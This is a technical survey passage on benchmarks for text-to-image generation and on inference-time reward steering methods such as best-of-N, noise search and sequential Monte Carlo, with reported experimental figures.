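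For that prompt, an object detector first looks for a bird and a motorcycle, accepting detections with a confidence above 0.3. The program then crops each object, replaces its background with grey, and uses CLIP to choose the best-matching colour from a list. The image passes only if both objects are present and both colours are right. An image of a motorcycle with a yellow fuel tank but no bird fails at the detection stage. For prompts that test counting, the program raises the confidence threshold to 0.9, because the detector otherwise finds too many copies. For prompts that test position, it compares the centres of the objects' bounding boxes and requires a minimum distance between them.

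GenEval's overall score is the average of its six task scores. On 1,200 images, Ghosh and colleagues found that GenEval agreed with annotators 83 percent of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 88 percent of the time. CLIPScore agreed with annotators 80 percent of the time overall, but was 22 points worse than GenEval on counting.

T2I-CompBench covers skills similar to GenEval's and adds the positions "in front of" and "behind". It also relies on detectors and image–text matching models. Some of its prompts came from a language model and are hard to draw, such as one about the flavours of an aged wine. DrawBench is a list of 200 prompts in 11 categories with no scoring method, so a "DrawBench result" depends on which score a paper uses.

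DrawBench is also small. Wu and colleagues found that the standard deviation of HPS v2 scores between groups of DrawBench prompts was 0.57 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.68 for version 2.0, while the two models' scores differed by only 0.08. They therefore made four lists of 800 prompts each, on which the standard deviations for these models ranged from 0.08 to 0.23.

### Why GenEval needed a successor

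GenEval's detector learned from ordinary photographs, and newer generators produce images that differ from its training data. A dining table seen from an unusual angle with no chairs around it can count as missing. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, asked three people to judge each image that eight generators made for the GenEval prompts. They also wrote a harder benchmark. The table gives the percentages for five of the generators:

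| Generator | GenEval, automatic | GenEval, people | GenEval 2, people | GenEval 2, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | 2.5 | 5.2 |
| SDXL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 4.3 | 9.1 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 15.3 | 21.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 26.8 | 33.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 31.0 | 44.6 |

For the two oldest models, the automatic GenEval score is within about 3 points of human judgement. For Gemini, it is 17.7 points too low, so Gemini scores below Qwen-Image even though people rate it slightly higher. Papers often report improvements of 2 or 3 points, so on recent generators the measurement error can be much larger than the claimed gain.

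In a later check with a similar result, *EPIC* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to re-examine 227 images that GenEval had marked as wrong, and GPT-5.5 judged 190 of them correct. The check covered only images GenEval had failed, so it doesn't measure how many wrong images GenEval had passed.

GenEval 2 has 800 prompts, each with three to ten "atoms" (objects, attributes, counts or relations). One of the hardest is "seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants". In December 2025, the best human-judged result came from Qwen-Image, with a language model first rewriting the prompts in more detail. It got 85.3 percent of individual atoms right and 35.8 percent of prompts fully correct. If each atom had succeeded independently at that rate, about 38 percent of the prompts would have been fully correct, so the low result is mostly due to small errors adding up.

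Soft-TIFA, the automatic score for GenEval 2, uses a vision-language model to answer one question per atom. An image's score is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the right answers. If three atoms get 0.95, 0.95 and 0.1, the ordinary mean is 0.67 but the geometric mean is 0.45, so one clear failure lowers the score sharply. Kamath and colleagues found that a correct image scored higher than an incorrect one 94.5 percent of the time. VQAScore, which uses a single question about the whole prompt, reached 92.4 percent with the same vision-language model. A Soft-TIFA score isn't the percentage of correct images, and it is higher than the human result for every generator in the table.

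Prompt fidelity and preference can also rank generators differently. SDXL has a higher average HPSv3 score than Stable Diffusion 3 (8.20 versus 5.31), but on GenEval, people judged only 56.6 percent of its images correct, compared with 75.2 percent for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. The two comparisons use different prompts, but a method that improves one measure need not improve the other.

### Multimodal models and people as judges

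Vision-language models can also judge images for any prompt. A researcher gives the model the prompt and one or two images, then asks for a rating or a winner. The answers can depend on how the images are presented. In *Draw and Tell* (2026), Qwen3-VL chose the right-hand image in 72 percent of the pairs it decided, and called only 6 of 3,800 pairs a tie. Placing each method's image on the right in half of the pairs prevents this bias from favouring either method, but the bias still makes a real difference harder to detect.

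Rating images separately removes the effect of position, but many images then get the same score. In one *Draw and Tell* test, which rated a trained model against its base model on a scale from 0 to 5, about 55 percent of the pairs had equal ratings. *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (2026) describes another weakness of multimodal judges: adding a worse image to the candidates can change which one the judge prefers. This is a particular concern for best-of-N, because it always chooses from a set.

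Evidence on whether these judges are better than simpler scores is mixed. Saxon and colleagues (2024) found in *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?* that metrics using vision-language models didn't significantly outperform CLIPScore, particularly on difficult errors that image generators make naturally. The models have improved since then, but Kamath and colleagues tested three generations of Qwen judges and found that VQAScore became less accurate on image generators released after the judge. Results from closed judges such as GPT-4o are also hard to reproduce, because the owner can change or withdraw the model.

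Human studies are still the standard for checking all these scores, but their reliability depends on the question. In the study by Kamath and colleagues, all three annotators agreed 85 percent of the time on whether an image matched a GenEval prompt. Pairs of ImageReward's annotators agreed only 65 percent of the time on which image they preferred. A preference study therefore needs many more judgements to detect a small improvement, and a reward model can't be expected to predict one person's taste much better than another person could.

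### Measuring a set of images

None of the scores for single images measures variety across images. If three images have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the average is 1. Replacing them with three copies of the best image raises the average to 2, because each image's reward doesn't depend on the others.

Population measures compare whole sets. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) uses an image classifier called Inception to turn every image into a list of features, then compares the mean m and covariance C of these features for real and generated images:

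FID = |m_real − m_gen|² + trace(C_real + C_gen − 2(C_real C_gen)^½)

With only one feature, the distance is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If real images have a standard deviation of 1 and generated images have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.2, the distance is 0.64, even though each generated image may look normal on its own.

The Inception score is computed from generated images alone. It is high when a classifier labels each image confidently and the labels vary across the set, so a model that makes only one perfect picture per class can still get a top score. CMMD compares real and generated images by computing the maximum mean discrepancy between their CLIP features. This distance depends on how similar images are within each set and how similar they are across the two sets. Unlike FID, CMMD doesn't reduce each set to a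 mean and a covariance.

FID can disagree badly with human preference. Kirstain and colleagues had people rank images from three generators, each at three guidance scales, for 100 captions. The correlation with human win rates was 0.917 for PickScore and −0.900 for FID. They suggest that strong guidance produces vivid images, which people like but which differ more from ordinary photographs. The raters saw only one image per caption from each setting, so they couldn't have noticed whether strong guidance made the images for a caption more alike.

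FID can also miss a lack of variety among images for the same prompt. Researchers often compute it from one image per prompt, so a model that always draws the same picture for a given prompt can still produce a varied set across thousands of prompts. A diversity score measures this variety directly by averaging the distance between every pair of several images generated for one prompt. Random noise would score well too, so researchers also need a measure of quality. *EvalGIM* (2024), a software library for evaluating image generators, plots realism, diversity and prompt consistency together to show which settings improve one only by worsening another.

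### The best image, the average, or one image per prompt

The same images can produce very different scores under different reporting rules. Suppose a model gets a prompt right 40 percent of the time. Averaging over its images gives a score of about 40 percent. Counting a success when at least one of four images is right gives 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87 percent. Using a reward model to pick one of the four will usually give a score between these two, depending on how well the reward model identifies correct images.

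The same effect raises continuous scores. If the rewards for a prompt follow a normal distribution, the best of 4 images is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 16 is 1.77 above, and the best of 100 is 2.51 above. A steering method that carries 16 particles and reports the best one should therefore be compared with the best of 16 independent images. If it reports the average of its particles, it should be compared with the average of independent images. Both comparisons also need a held-out metric, because selecting images by a reward raises their scores on that reward.

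A single paper can judge generators by their best image in one measurement and by their average in another. When Xu and colleagues compared six generators, people picked the best of 10 images from each and ranked those picks, while the ImageReward scores were averages over all 10. The two rankings agreed exactly, but in general a generator with uneven quality does better when people see only its best images.

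Averaging scores over more images per prompt reduces noise without raising the expected score. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) estimates that scoring one image per prompt gives a standard error of 1.3 points for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 2.4 points for FLUX.2-klein, and averaging four images roughly halves both. *DraCo* (2025) generated only one image for each of GenEval's 553 prompts because its model was slow. For a model that is right 80 percent of the time, random variation across that many images can give a standard error of up to about 1.7 points, nearly as large as many reported gains.

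Prompt rewriting can matter even more. In tests by Kamath and colleagues, it raised FLUX.1-dev's automatic GenEval score from 62.9 to 79.6 without any search or reward model.

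## Searching over the starting noise

A deterministic sampler turns each starting noise into exactly one image, so a search can treat the sampler, decoder and reward model as a single black box that takes in noise and returns a score. The search needs no gradients and scores only finished images, but it has to generate a full image for every candidate.

### Best-of-N and its diminishing returns

Best-of-N, which search papers often call random search, generates N images independently and keeps the one with the highest reward. The table gives its expected gain over a single image when rewards are normally distributed, with values from the web page *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. The last column lists the largest possible KL divergence of best-of-N from the unsteered model, in nats (units based on natural logarithms).

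| Images generated (N) | Expected gain, in standard deviations | Maximum drift, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 3.17 |
| 200 | 2.75 | 4.30 |

The first three extra images add 1.03 standard deviations, but the 48 extra images needed to go from 16 to 64 add only 0.58. The gain keeps growing with N, but very slowly, because it can't exceed √(2 log N) standard deviations.

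To see where the drift figures come from, rank all the images the model could make by reward, and let u be the fraction that score lower than a given image. Best-of-N multiplies that image's probability by

N × u^(N−1)

because any of the N candidates could be that image, and the other N − 1 must all score lower. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this factor over the images that best-of-N selects. For those images the average of log u is −1/N, so the result is

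log N − (N − 1)/N

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is only an upper bound, though many papers had treated it as exact. It is close to exact when the model rarely produces the same output twice and every output has a different reward, which is roughly true of images scored by a preference model. It can be far too high when many outputs share a reward. In their example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. The true drift never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula's value grows without limit as candidates are added. The same happens with a reward that only checks whether the yellow bird is present, because further candidates change nothing once one has passed.

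For normally distributed rewards, best-of-N also drifts little further from the base model than its reward gain requires. The reward-tilted distribution reaches any given average reward with the smallest possible KL divergence, which is g²/2 nats when the average rises by g standard deviations. Best-of-64 raises the average by 2.34 standard deviations with a divergence of 3.17 nats, and the minimum for that gain is 2.75.

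The factor N × u^(N−1) is never larger than N, which gives some protection against strange images. If a defect appears in one of every 10,000 unsteered images, it can appear in at most 64 of every 10,000 images that best-of-64 selects, however highly the reward model scores it. The protection is much weaker for common flaws. If 5 percent of a model's images have garish colours and the reward model ranks all of these above the rest, best-of-64 will select a garish image 96 percent of the time, because at least one of the 64 candidates will be garish that often.

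Beirami and colleagues also bound the win rate, which is how often the reward model scores the selected image above a fresh one. A fresh image wins only if it is the best of all N + 1 images, so the selected image wins at most N/(N + 1) of the time, or 98.5 percent for N = 64. People may disagree with the reward model's scores.

### Zero-order search

Best-of-N learns nothing from the candidates it has already scored. Zero-order search uses them to decide where to look next. ("Zero-order" means that it uses only the values of the reward and no gradients.) Ma and colleagues run it as follows:

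1. Draw a random starting noise, called the pivot.
2. Make a few neighbours by changing the pivot by a fixed distance.
3. Generate an image from each neighbour and score it.
4. Make the best neighbour the new pivot, and go back to step 2.

This is a local search, since every candidate lies near an earlier one, whereas best-of-N searches globally and can draw candidates from anywhere in the space of noises. Local search works because a small change to the noise usually makes a small change to the image.

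Searching locally can fail on the prompt for a yellow bird and a black motorcycle. If the first pivot leads to a motorcycle with a yellow fuel tank and no bird, its neighbours probably lead to similar pictures. The search may then use its whole budget choosing the best picture of a motorcycle without a bird. By contrast, if one random noise in five gives a correct image, 20 independent noises will all fail only about 1 percent of the time.

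Once local search has found a good layout, it has an advantage over best-of-N because it can accumulate improvements, while best-of-N would have to find them all in one noise sample. But local search improves slowly because the noise has so many dimensions (65,536 in SDXL). A random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 1/256 with the direction that raises the reward fastest, so nearly all of each step does nothing to raise the reward.

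The step size determines how local the search is. In tests on ImageNet classes, Ma and colleagues found that small steps used compute less efficiently. Large steps gave the highest Inception score, but the images became less varied, and the Fréchet distance began to worsen after about 1,000 function evaluations. Using more than four neighbours per round helped little.

### The test on FLUX.1-dev

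Ma and colleagues choose the reward model, which they call the verifier, separately from the algorithm that proposes new noises, so they can try each reward with each algorithm. Earlier work had usually chosen the two together. The algorithms were best-of-N, zero-order search and search over paths, which branches partway through denoising. The rewards were the aesthetic predictor, CLIPScore, ImageReward and an ensemble of all three. Because the scores have different scales, the ensemble ranks the candidates by each score and picks the one with the best average rank.

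The main test used FLUX.1-dev and the 200 DrawBench prompts. Each image took 30 function evaluations, and each search had a budget of 2,880, enough for 96 images per prompt. Gemini 1.5 Flash served as a held-out grader. It rated the final images from 0 to 100 on five qualities, and its score is the average of those ratings.

| Reward used for search | Algorithm | ImageReward | Gemini grader |
|---|---|---|---|
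| None | None | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| ImageReward | Best-of-N | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| ImageReward | Zero-order | 1.50 | 86.22 |
| ImageReward | Search over paths | 1.49 | 86.33 |
| Ensemble | Best-of-N | 1.41 | 88.18 |
| Ensemble | Zero-order | 1.38 | 87.25 |
| Ensemble | Search over paths | 1.34 | 86.84 |

Searching with the ensemble raised ImageReward less than searching with ImageReward alone, but it gave the higher grader score. A candidate has to do reasonably well on all three scores to win, so one model's mistakes are less likely to determine the result.

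In a run with the ensemble and best-of-N, 64 rounds of search raised the grader's ratings for originality from 67.6 to 75.4, emotional effect from 74.0 to 79.3 and accuracy to the prompt from 89.4 to 93.8. Visual quality rose only from 93.0 to 93.6, and consistency stayed at 97.0. FLUX.1-dev already made clean images, so the search mostly chose between different contents and compositions.

On T2I-CompBench, which measures how well images match their prompts, best-of-N with ImageReward raised scores from 0.77 to 0.83 for colour, from 0.62 to 0.68 for object counts and from 0.24 to 0.32 for spatial relations, using 64 candidates and 1,920 function evaluations. These gains are good evidence that the search did more than exploit ImageReward, since the benchmark's own models were not used to choose the images. Spatial relations were still the weakest category by far, which suggests that FLUX.1-dev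 often produced no correct arrangement among the 64 candidates, or that ImageReward did not score the correct images highest.

### Why best-of-N did so well

Across four rewards and four measures, best-of-N matched or beat both other algorithms on 14 of the 16 scores. The two exceptions were the aesthetic score when the search optimized CLIPScore, and CLIPScore when the search optimized the aesthetic score. In both cases, optimizing one reward more strongly lowered the other.

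Ma and colleagues attribute the result to locality. All the measures score one image at a time, and best-of-N moves fastest toward images the reward model scores highly, while the local methods have to refine candidates that may have started out poor. The budget adds to their disadvantage, because with two neighbours per round, 96 images allow only 48 small steps from a single random noise. Best-of-96 has an expected gain of 2.49 standard deviations under the normal model.

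The ranking could change with a measure that covers a whole set of images. On ImageNet, the local methods preserved more variety, and their Fréchet distances worsened less. This matters much more for generating many different images of one class than for generating a single good picture.

These results suggest two ways to improve on best-of-N. One is to search fewer dimensions, so that each step has more effect. The other is to start with a global search and refine only the best noises it finds.

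### Spectral Evolution Search

*Spectral Evolution Search* (Ye, Duan et al., 2026) reduces the number of dimensions to search by varying only the coarse patterns in the noise. The noise can be split into low frequencies, which vary slowly across the image, and high frequencies, which vary from one position to the next. When Ye and colleagues changed different frequency bands of SDXL's starting noise by equal amounts, changes to the low frequencies rearranged the image, while changes to the high frequencies barely affected it.

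Their explanation follows from the coarse-to-fine order of denoising. At first, the sampler shrinks a change to the noise along with the noise itself. The shrinking stops once the image signal at that frequency becomes stronger than the noise. Images have more power at low frequencies, so this happens earlier there and more of the change survives. Under simplifying assumptions (the network responds linearly and treats each frequency separately), the effect of a change is proportional to

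frequency^(−β/2)

where β describes how quickly the power of images falls with frequency. Ye and colleagues measured β at about 1.29 for SDXL's latents, so doubling the frequency reduces the effect by about 36 percent. Measurements in eight frequency bands, averaged over 100 prompts, followed a power law closely.

The search itself has five steps:

1. Draw a random noise and use a wavelet transform, which separates coarse patterns from fine ones, to split it. Keep the fine part fixed.
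2. Give each coarse number a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, as in ordinary noise.
3. Draw 10 sets of coarse numbers, combine each with the fixed fine part, then generate and score the images.
4. Set the mean and variance of each number's distribution to match the best five sets found so far.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the budget runs out, then draw the final noise from the fitted distribution.

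Steps 2 to 5 are a standard optimiser called the cross-entropy method. For SDXL, the coarse part has only 256 numbers out of 65,536.

Spectral Evolution Search, using 200 images of 50 steps each, raised SDXL's average ImageReward score on DrawBench from −0.14 to 1.62, compared with 1.54 for best-of-200. On FLUX.1-dev, with prompts from Pick-a-Pic, it raised the score from 1.02 to 1.79, compared with 1.67 for best-of-N. On the newer Qwen-Image (2025), it raised PickScore from 21.78 to 23.45, compared with 23.16. Best-of-N alone achieves most of the improvement. Across five rewards, Spectral Evolution Search's gain was 2 to 18 percent larger than best-of-N's on SDXL and 11 to 38 percent larger on FLUX.1-dev.

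Best-of-200 raised ImageReward by 1.68 on SDXL but by only 0.65 on FLUX.1-dev. If the rewards were normally distributed, these gains would imply standard deviations of about 0.61 and 0.24. Ma and colleagues' result on FLUX.1-dev also implies about 0.24. Best-of-N gains less when a model's images for a prompt all score about the same, so a method that can build up improvements has more room to help. If the rewards were normal, best-of-N would need about 1,000 images to match what Spectral Evolution Search achieved on FLUX.1-dev with 200. That estimate is rough because ImageReward scores seldom go much above 2, so they can't be exactly normal.

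Ye and colleagues tested their method with parts removed, using SDXL and the aesthetic predictor. The full method, which uses the cross-entropy method to search the coarse part of the noise, scored 6.49. The cross-entropy method scored 5.96 when it searched all frequencies and 5.66 when it searched a random subspace of the same size as the coarse part. Random search over the coarse part scored 6.28. Ordinary best-of-N scored 6.35 in the main comparison, higher than all three reduced versions.

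### Trust-Region Noise Search

Schweiger, Cremers and Ram (2026), in *Trust-Region Noise Search for Black-Box Alignment of Diffusion and Flow Models*, instead combine global and local search. In their image experiments, the first 20 percent of the budget goes to random noises. The 15 best become the centres of "trust regions", the neighbourhoods the method searches for improvements. In each round, it generates 20 images from noises near these centres, changing a random 10 to 90 percent of the numbers in each noise. It then moves the centres to the 15 best noises found so far, so regions that do badly soon disappear.

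Each region grows by a factor of 1.5 after three improvements in a row and shrinks by the same factor after three failures in a row. Its size has to be limited so that the altered noise still resembles the noise the model was trained on. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, images became visibly noisy when the region's width reached about 1.6. With only 5 percent of the numbers changed, they stayed coherent up to a width of 6.4. Both settings add roughly a fifth of the original noise's variance, so the total amount of change seems to matter more than how many numbers are changed.

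The tests used DrawBench and 400 images per prompt, with 50 steps each for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 8 for SDXL-Lightning, a faster version of SDXL. This table puts the ImageReward results beside those for Spectral Evolution Search:

| New method | Model | Images | No search | Best-of-N | Zero-order | New method's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Evolution | SDXL | 200 | −0.14 | 1.54 | 1.31 | 1.62 |
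| Spectral Evolution | FLUX.1-dev | 200 | 1.02 | 1.67 | 1.54 | 1.79 |
| Trust-Region | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 400 | −0.16 | 1.44 | 1.50 | 1.62 |
| Trust-Region | SDXL-Lightning | 400 | 0.50 | 1.54 | 1.59 | 1.66 |

The rows don't show which new method is better, since the models and budgets differ. Zero-order search lost to best-of-N in Ye and colleagues' tests but beat it in Schweiger and colleagues' tests, likely in part because the starting points differed. Ye and colleagues started from one random noise, as Ma and colleagues did. Schweiger and colleagues started from the best of 20, and even a short global search like this can keep a local search from being stuck with a bad layout. They also had twice the budget.

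Most of Trust-Region Noise Search's advantage over zero-order search came from its longer global phase, multiple centres and partial changes to the noise. Adapting the size of the regions contributed only 0.02 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where a version with fixed-size regions scored 1.60.

An older general-purpose optimiser, diagonal CMA-ES, did about as well as Trust-Region Noise Search on images. Like the cross-entropy method, it fits a normal distribution to the best candidates. It scored lower than Trust-Region Noise Search on Stable Diffusion 1.5 (1.56) and slightly higher on SDXL-Lightning (1.67). On SDXL-Lightning it searched all 65,536 numbers, so reducing the number of dimensions isn't always necessary, even though Ye and colleagues got a poor result from a full search. In a test on designing small molecules, however, diagonal CMA-ES did no better than best-of-N, while Trust-Region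 Noise Search had the best results with nearly the same settings as before.

Local search also depends on a deterministic sampler. When Schweiger and colleagues switched Stable Diffusion 1.5 to a stochastic sampler, the score of Trust-Region Noise Search fell from 1.62 to 1.52, while best-of-N stayed at about 1.44. A stochastic sampler adds fresh noise at every step, so similar starting noises no longer lead to similar images, and a good candidate is weaker evidence that its neighbours are good.

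The scores in the table are all for the reward that the search maximised. Ye and colleagues also scored each set of images on the four rewards that the search hadn't used, and their method generally beat the alternatives on those too. Schweiger and colleagues show images that got high rewards without depicting what the prompt asked for. They also warn that their method converges on one region of noise, so it is better suited to producing one image than a varied set.

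Searching over the starting noise takes much longer than ordinary generation. On one A100 GPU, Stable Diffusion 1.5 took 2.5 seconds to make a single image, 208 seconds for best-of-400 and 227 seconds for Trust-Region Noise Search. Nearly all the time went into generating and scoring candidates, so the most direct way to save time is to make each candidate with fewer steps and use the full number only for the final image. This works if the rough images' scores rank the noises in approximately the right order. Ye and colleagues used a 4-step version of SDXL for the candidates, which cut the search time by about 85 percent. On FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Image, their method with 10-step candidates still beat best-of-N with 50-step candidates.

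## Resampling partial images during generation

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) selects among partial images, called particles, so that it doesn't have to finish every candidate. At intervals during denoising, it drops poor particles and replaces them with copies of promising ones.

### Propose, score, resample

Singhal and colleagues call their version Feynman–Kac steering, after a family of methods for simulating rare events. It has five steps:

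1. Draw k random starting noises, one for each particle.
2. Propose: move every particle forward by some denoising steps, using a stochastic sampler so that copies drift apart.
3. Score: run the reward model on each particle's denoised estimate and turn the result into a positive weight, called a potential.
4. Resample: draw k new particles from the current k, with replacement, choosing each with probability proportional to its potential.
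5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the images are finished.

The method needs no reward gradient, so any function that scores an image will do.

The potentials have to satisfy one condition. Over a whole run, they must multiply to the weight that defines the reward-tilted distribution:

G_T × … × G_1 × G_0 = exp(λ × r(x_0))

Each resampling step multiplies the probability of a particle's path by the particle's potential at that step. If the product of the potentials along the path equals exp(λ × r(x_0)), the finished images get exactly the extra weight that the target gives them. Many choices of potentials meet this condition. For example, setting every potential except the last to 1 gives soft best-of-N.

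Suppose that four particles reach their first resampling with estimated rewards of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0. Singhal and colleagues use λ = 10 for images, which gives these weights:

| Estimated reward | exp(10 × reward) | Share of the weight | Expected copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7 | 0.0002 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 148 | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 8,103 | 0.268 | 1.07 |
| 1.0 | 22,026 | 0.727 | 2.91 |

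The effective sample size measures how many particles carry meaningful weight. It is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares of the total weight, and it ranges from 1, when one particle has all the weight, to k, when the weights are equal. In this example it is about 1.7. Resampling eliminates both low-scoring particles 98 percent of the time, and 28 percent of the time all four new particles are copies of the same one. At λ = 2, the effective sample size would be 3.1.

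Resampling loses variety even when the scores don't distinguish between the particles. If all four weights are equal, random drawing still keeps only 2.7 of the four particles on average. A run that resamples several times can therefore end with four versions of one picture.

### Three kinds of potential

Singhal and colleagues compare three potentials, all based on the reward of the denoised estimate:

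- Difference: exp(λ × (current reward − reward at the previous resampling))
- Max: exp(λ × highest reward so far)
- Sum: exp(λ × sum of the rewards so far)

The difference potentials satisfy the condition almost automatically, because the intermediate rewards cancel when the potentials are multiplied. For the max and sum potentials to satisfy it, the last potential must be exp(λ × r(x_0)) divided by the product of the earlier ones.

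For example, two particles might both score 0.9 now, but one scored 0.9 at the previous resampling and the other 0.5. At λ = 10, the difference potential gives the improved particle 55 times as much weight, because the steady one already received extra copies for its earlier 0.9. The max potential gives them equal weight, and the sum potential gives the steady particle 55 times as much.

The max potential counts the same high reward at every resampling. With λ = 10, a particle whose reward stays at 1.0 through four resamplings accumulates a weight of exp(40), as if λ were 40. To restore the target distribution, the last potential then has to favour a particle that stayed at 0.9 over one that stayed at 1.0 by a factor of 20. Returning the highest-scoring finished image skips this correction. That suits a user who wants one good picture, but the image is no longer a sample from the reward-tilted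 distribution.

On SDXL with four particles, the average GenEval score over all particles was 0.633 with the max potential, 0.613 with the sum and 0.603 with the difference. With eight particles, the scores were 0.648, 0.634 and 0.640, in the same order. The max potential also scored highest on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1. Singhal and colleagues point out that ImageReward has an upper limit of about 2, so a particle that reaches it early gets no further increase under the difference potential. They also found that the max potential can leave less variety at the same λ. Part of its lead may therefore come from stronger selection, which a larger λ could also provide.

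### How often to resample

A partial image changes little from one step to the next, so resampling at every step would mostly reuse old information, reduce variety and add calls to the decoder and reward model. Singhal and colleagues resample only at intervals. In their 100-step image tests, they resample after steps 20, 40, 60 and 80 and again at the end. Four steered SDXL images took 43.5 seconds on one A100 GPU, only slightly longer than the 42.3 seconds for four independent ones.

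Another option is to use the effective sample size to decide when to resample. SMC methods usually resample only when it falls below half the number of particles, and otherwise carry the weights forward. Singhal and colleagues give the opposite rule in their appendix, which is to skip resampling when the effective sample size is below half. That would preserve variety by avoiding the most drastic resamplings, including the one in the example above.

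### A guarantee for unlimited particles

Singhal and colleagues cite a result showing that the distribution of the particles converges to the reward-tilted distribution as the number of particles grows without limit. This holds for any potentials that satisfy the product condition, even when the intermediate rewards predict the final one poorly. Poor predictions mean that more particles are needed, but the result doesn't specify how many.

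Oh, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment*, stress that the number of particles SMC needs can grow exponentially with the KL divergence between the target and the distribution that supplies the particles. If only one starting noise in 1,000 leads to a suitable layout, and the target puts all its weight on such noises, the divergence is log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. SMC then needs about e^6.9, or 1,000, particles, which is about as many as it takes to find a suitable noise by luck. Oh and colleagues prove a similar bound for any reward with a large enough gap between a rare good region and everything else, and give the example of a reward for a layout that requires a person on top of a car.

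Setting λ = 10 for ImageReward makes the target distribution hard to sample. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the gain that Kim and colleagues measured for best-of-4 implies that scores for a single prompt have a standard deviation of about 0.72. If the scores were normally distributed, the target would be 26 nats from the base model, and reweighting finished images would take roughly 200 billion of them. The true number is far smaller because ImageReward has an upper limit, and resampling in stages can reduce it further. Still, we shouldn't expect four particles to sample this target accurately. Experiments are needed to show whether they produce better images than four independent attempts.

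### The test against best-of-4

Singhal and colleagues steered four Stable Diffusion models with ImageReward, using the max potential and four particles, and kept the highest-scoring particle. Best-of-4 sampling instead generated four images independently and kept the highest-scoring one. They used GenEval as a held-out metric.

| Model | GenEval, one image | GenEval, best-of-4 | GenEval, steering | ImageReward, best-of-4 | ImageReward, steering |
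|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.441 | 0.546 | 0.549 | 0.800 | 0.927 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.448 | 0.524 | 0.546 | 0.737 | 0.898 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.510 | 0.617 | 0.629 | 0.888 | 1.006 |
| SDXL | 0.557 | 0.635 | 0.649 | 1.236 | 1.298 |

Steering scored higher than best-of-4 on GenEval for every model, but best-of-4 alone accounts for 77 to 97 percent of the improvement. On SDXL, choosing among four finished images adds 7.8 points and resampling adds another 1.4. With one selected image for each of the 553 prompts, a score near 0.64 would have a standard error of about 2 points, so the SDXL difference could be due to chance. A small real benefit is more likely because steering scored higher on every model, although Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 are closely related. On the human preference score HPS, which was also held out, steering scored higher than best-of-4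 on three models and slightly lower on Stable Diffusion 1.5 (0.263 versus 0.265).

Resampling helped much more in a test with a rare property. Singhal and colleagues steered SSD-LM, a diffusion model that writes text, toward toxic language, as a developer might do to look for dangerous behaviour. A held-out classifier labelled 1.2 percent of ordinary outputs toxic, compared with 8.1 percent for best-of-8 and 29.7 percent for steering with eight particles. When success is this rare, eight independent attempts usually all fail, while resampling can build on partial progress. The size of the advantage may not carry over to images, because text differs from images and these runs resampled 50 times.

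### Where best-of-N wins

A 2026 comparison by Kim and colleagues gives a less favourable result for small numbers of particles. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the GenEval prompts, resampled every 20 steps, and kept the image with the highest ImageReward score under both methods:

| Number of images or particles | Best-of-N | SMC, best particle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.414 | 0.336 |
| 4 | 0.739 | 0.692 |
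| 8 | 0.948 | 1.015 |
| 16 | 1.133 | 1.201 |
| 32 | 1.256 | 1.331 |
| 64 | 1.346 | 1.438 |

SMC scores lower than independent sampling with two or four particles, but higher with eight or more. At the top of the range, SMC with 32 particles scores nearly as well as 64 independent images, so resampling saves almost half the generation work. The comparison covers only the reward that both methods were maximising.

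At four particles, this result contradicts Singhal and colleagues, who measured ImageReward scores of 0.898 for steering and 0.737 for best-of-4 on the same model. They used different prompts, taken from the ImageReward paper. Kim and colleagues also don't report the λ or the potential they used for SMC, and Singhal and colleagues' measurements on Stable Diffusion 1.4 show that these settings affect the results. In this table, "spread" means resampling after steps 20, 40, 60 and 80, and "early" means resampling several times within the first 30 steps. Both schedules also resample at the end. Diversity is the average squared distance between the four images' CLIP features.

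| Four images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Average ImageReward | Best ImageReward | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.234 | 0.800 | 0.348 |
| Steering, λ = 10, spread | 0.811 | 0.927 | 0.091 |
| Steering, λ = 10, early | 0.506 | 0.783 | 0.193 |
| Steering, λ = 1, spread | 0.502 | 0.763 | 0.173 |
| Steering, λ = 1, early | 0.368 | 0.723 | 0.236 |

All four settings raise the average, but only λ = 10 with spread resampling produces a best image that beats the best from independent sampling. It was also the only combination tested that beat best-of-4 on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL. If Kim and colleagues used a weaker setting, that alone could explain their result at four particles.

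Resampling raises the average by replacing poor particles, but it also makes the particles more alike, which leaves less to gain from choosing the best one. With independent images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the best of four scores 0.57 above the average. With the strongest steering, that lead is only 0.12. The average rises by 0.58 and the lead shrinks by 0.45, so the best image improves by just 0.13. In the weaker settings, the lead shrinks by more than the average rises, so the best image scores lower than it would without steering.

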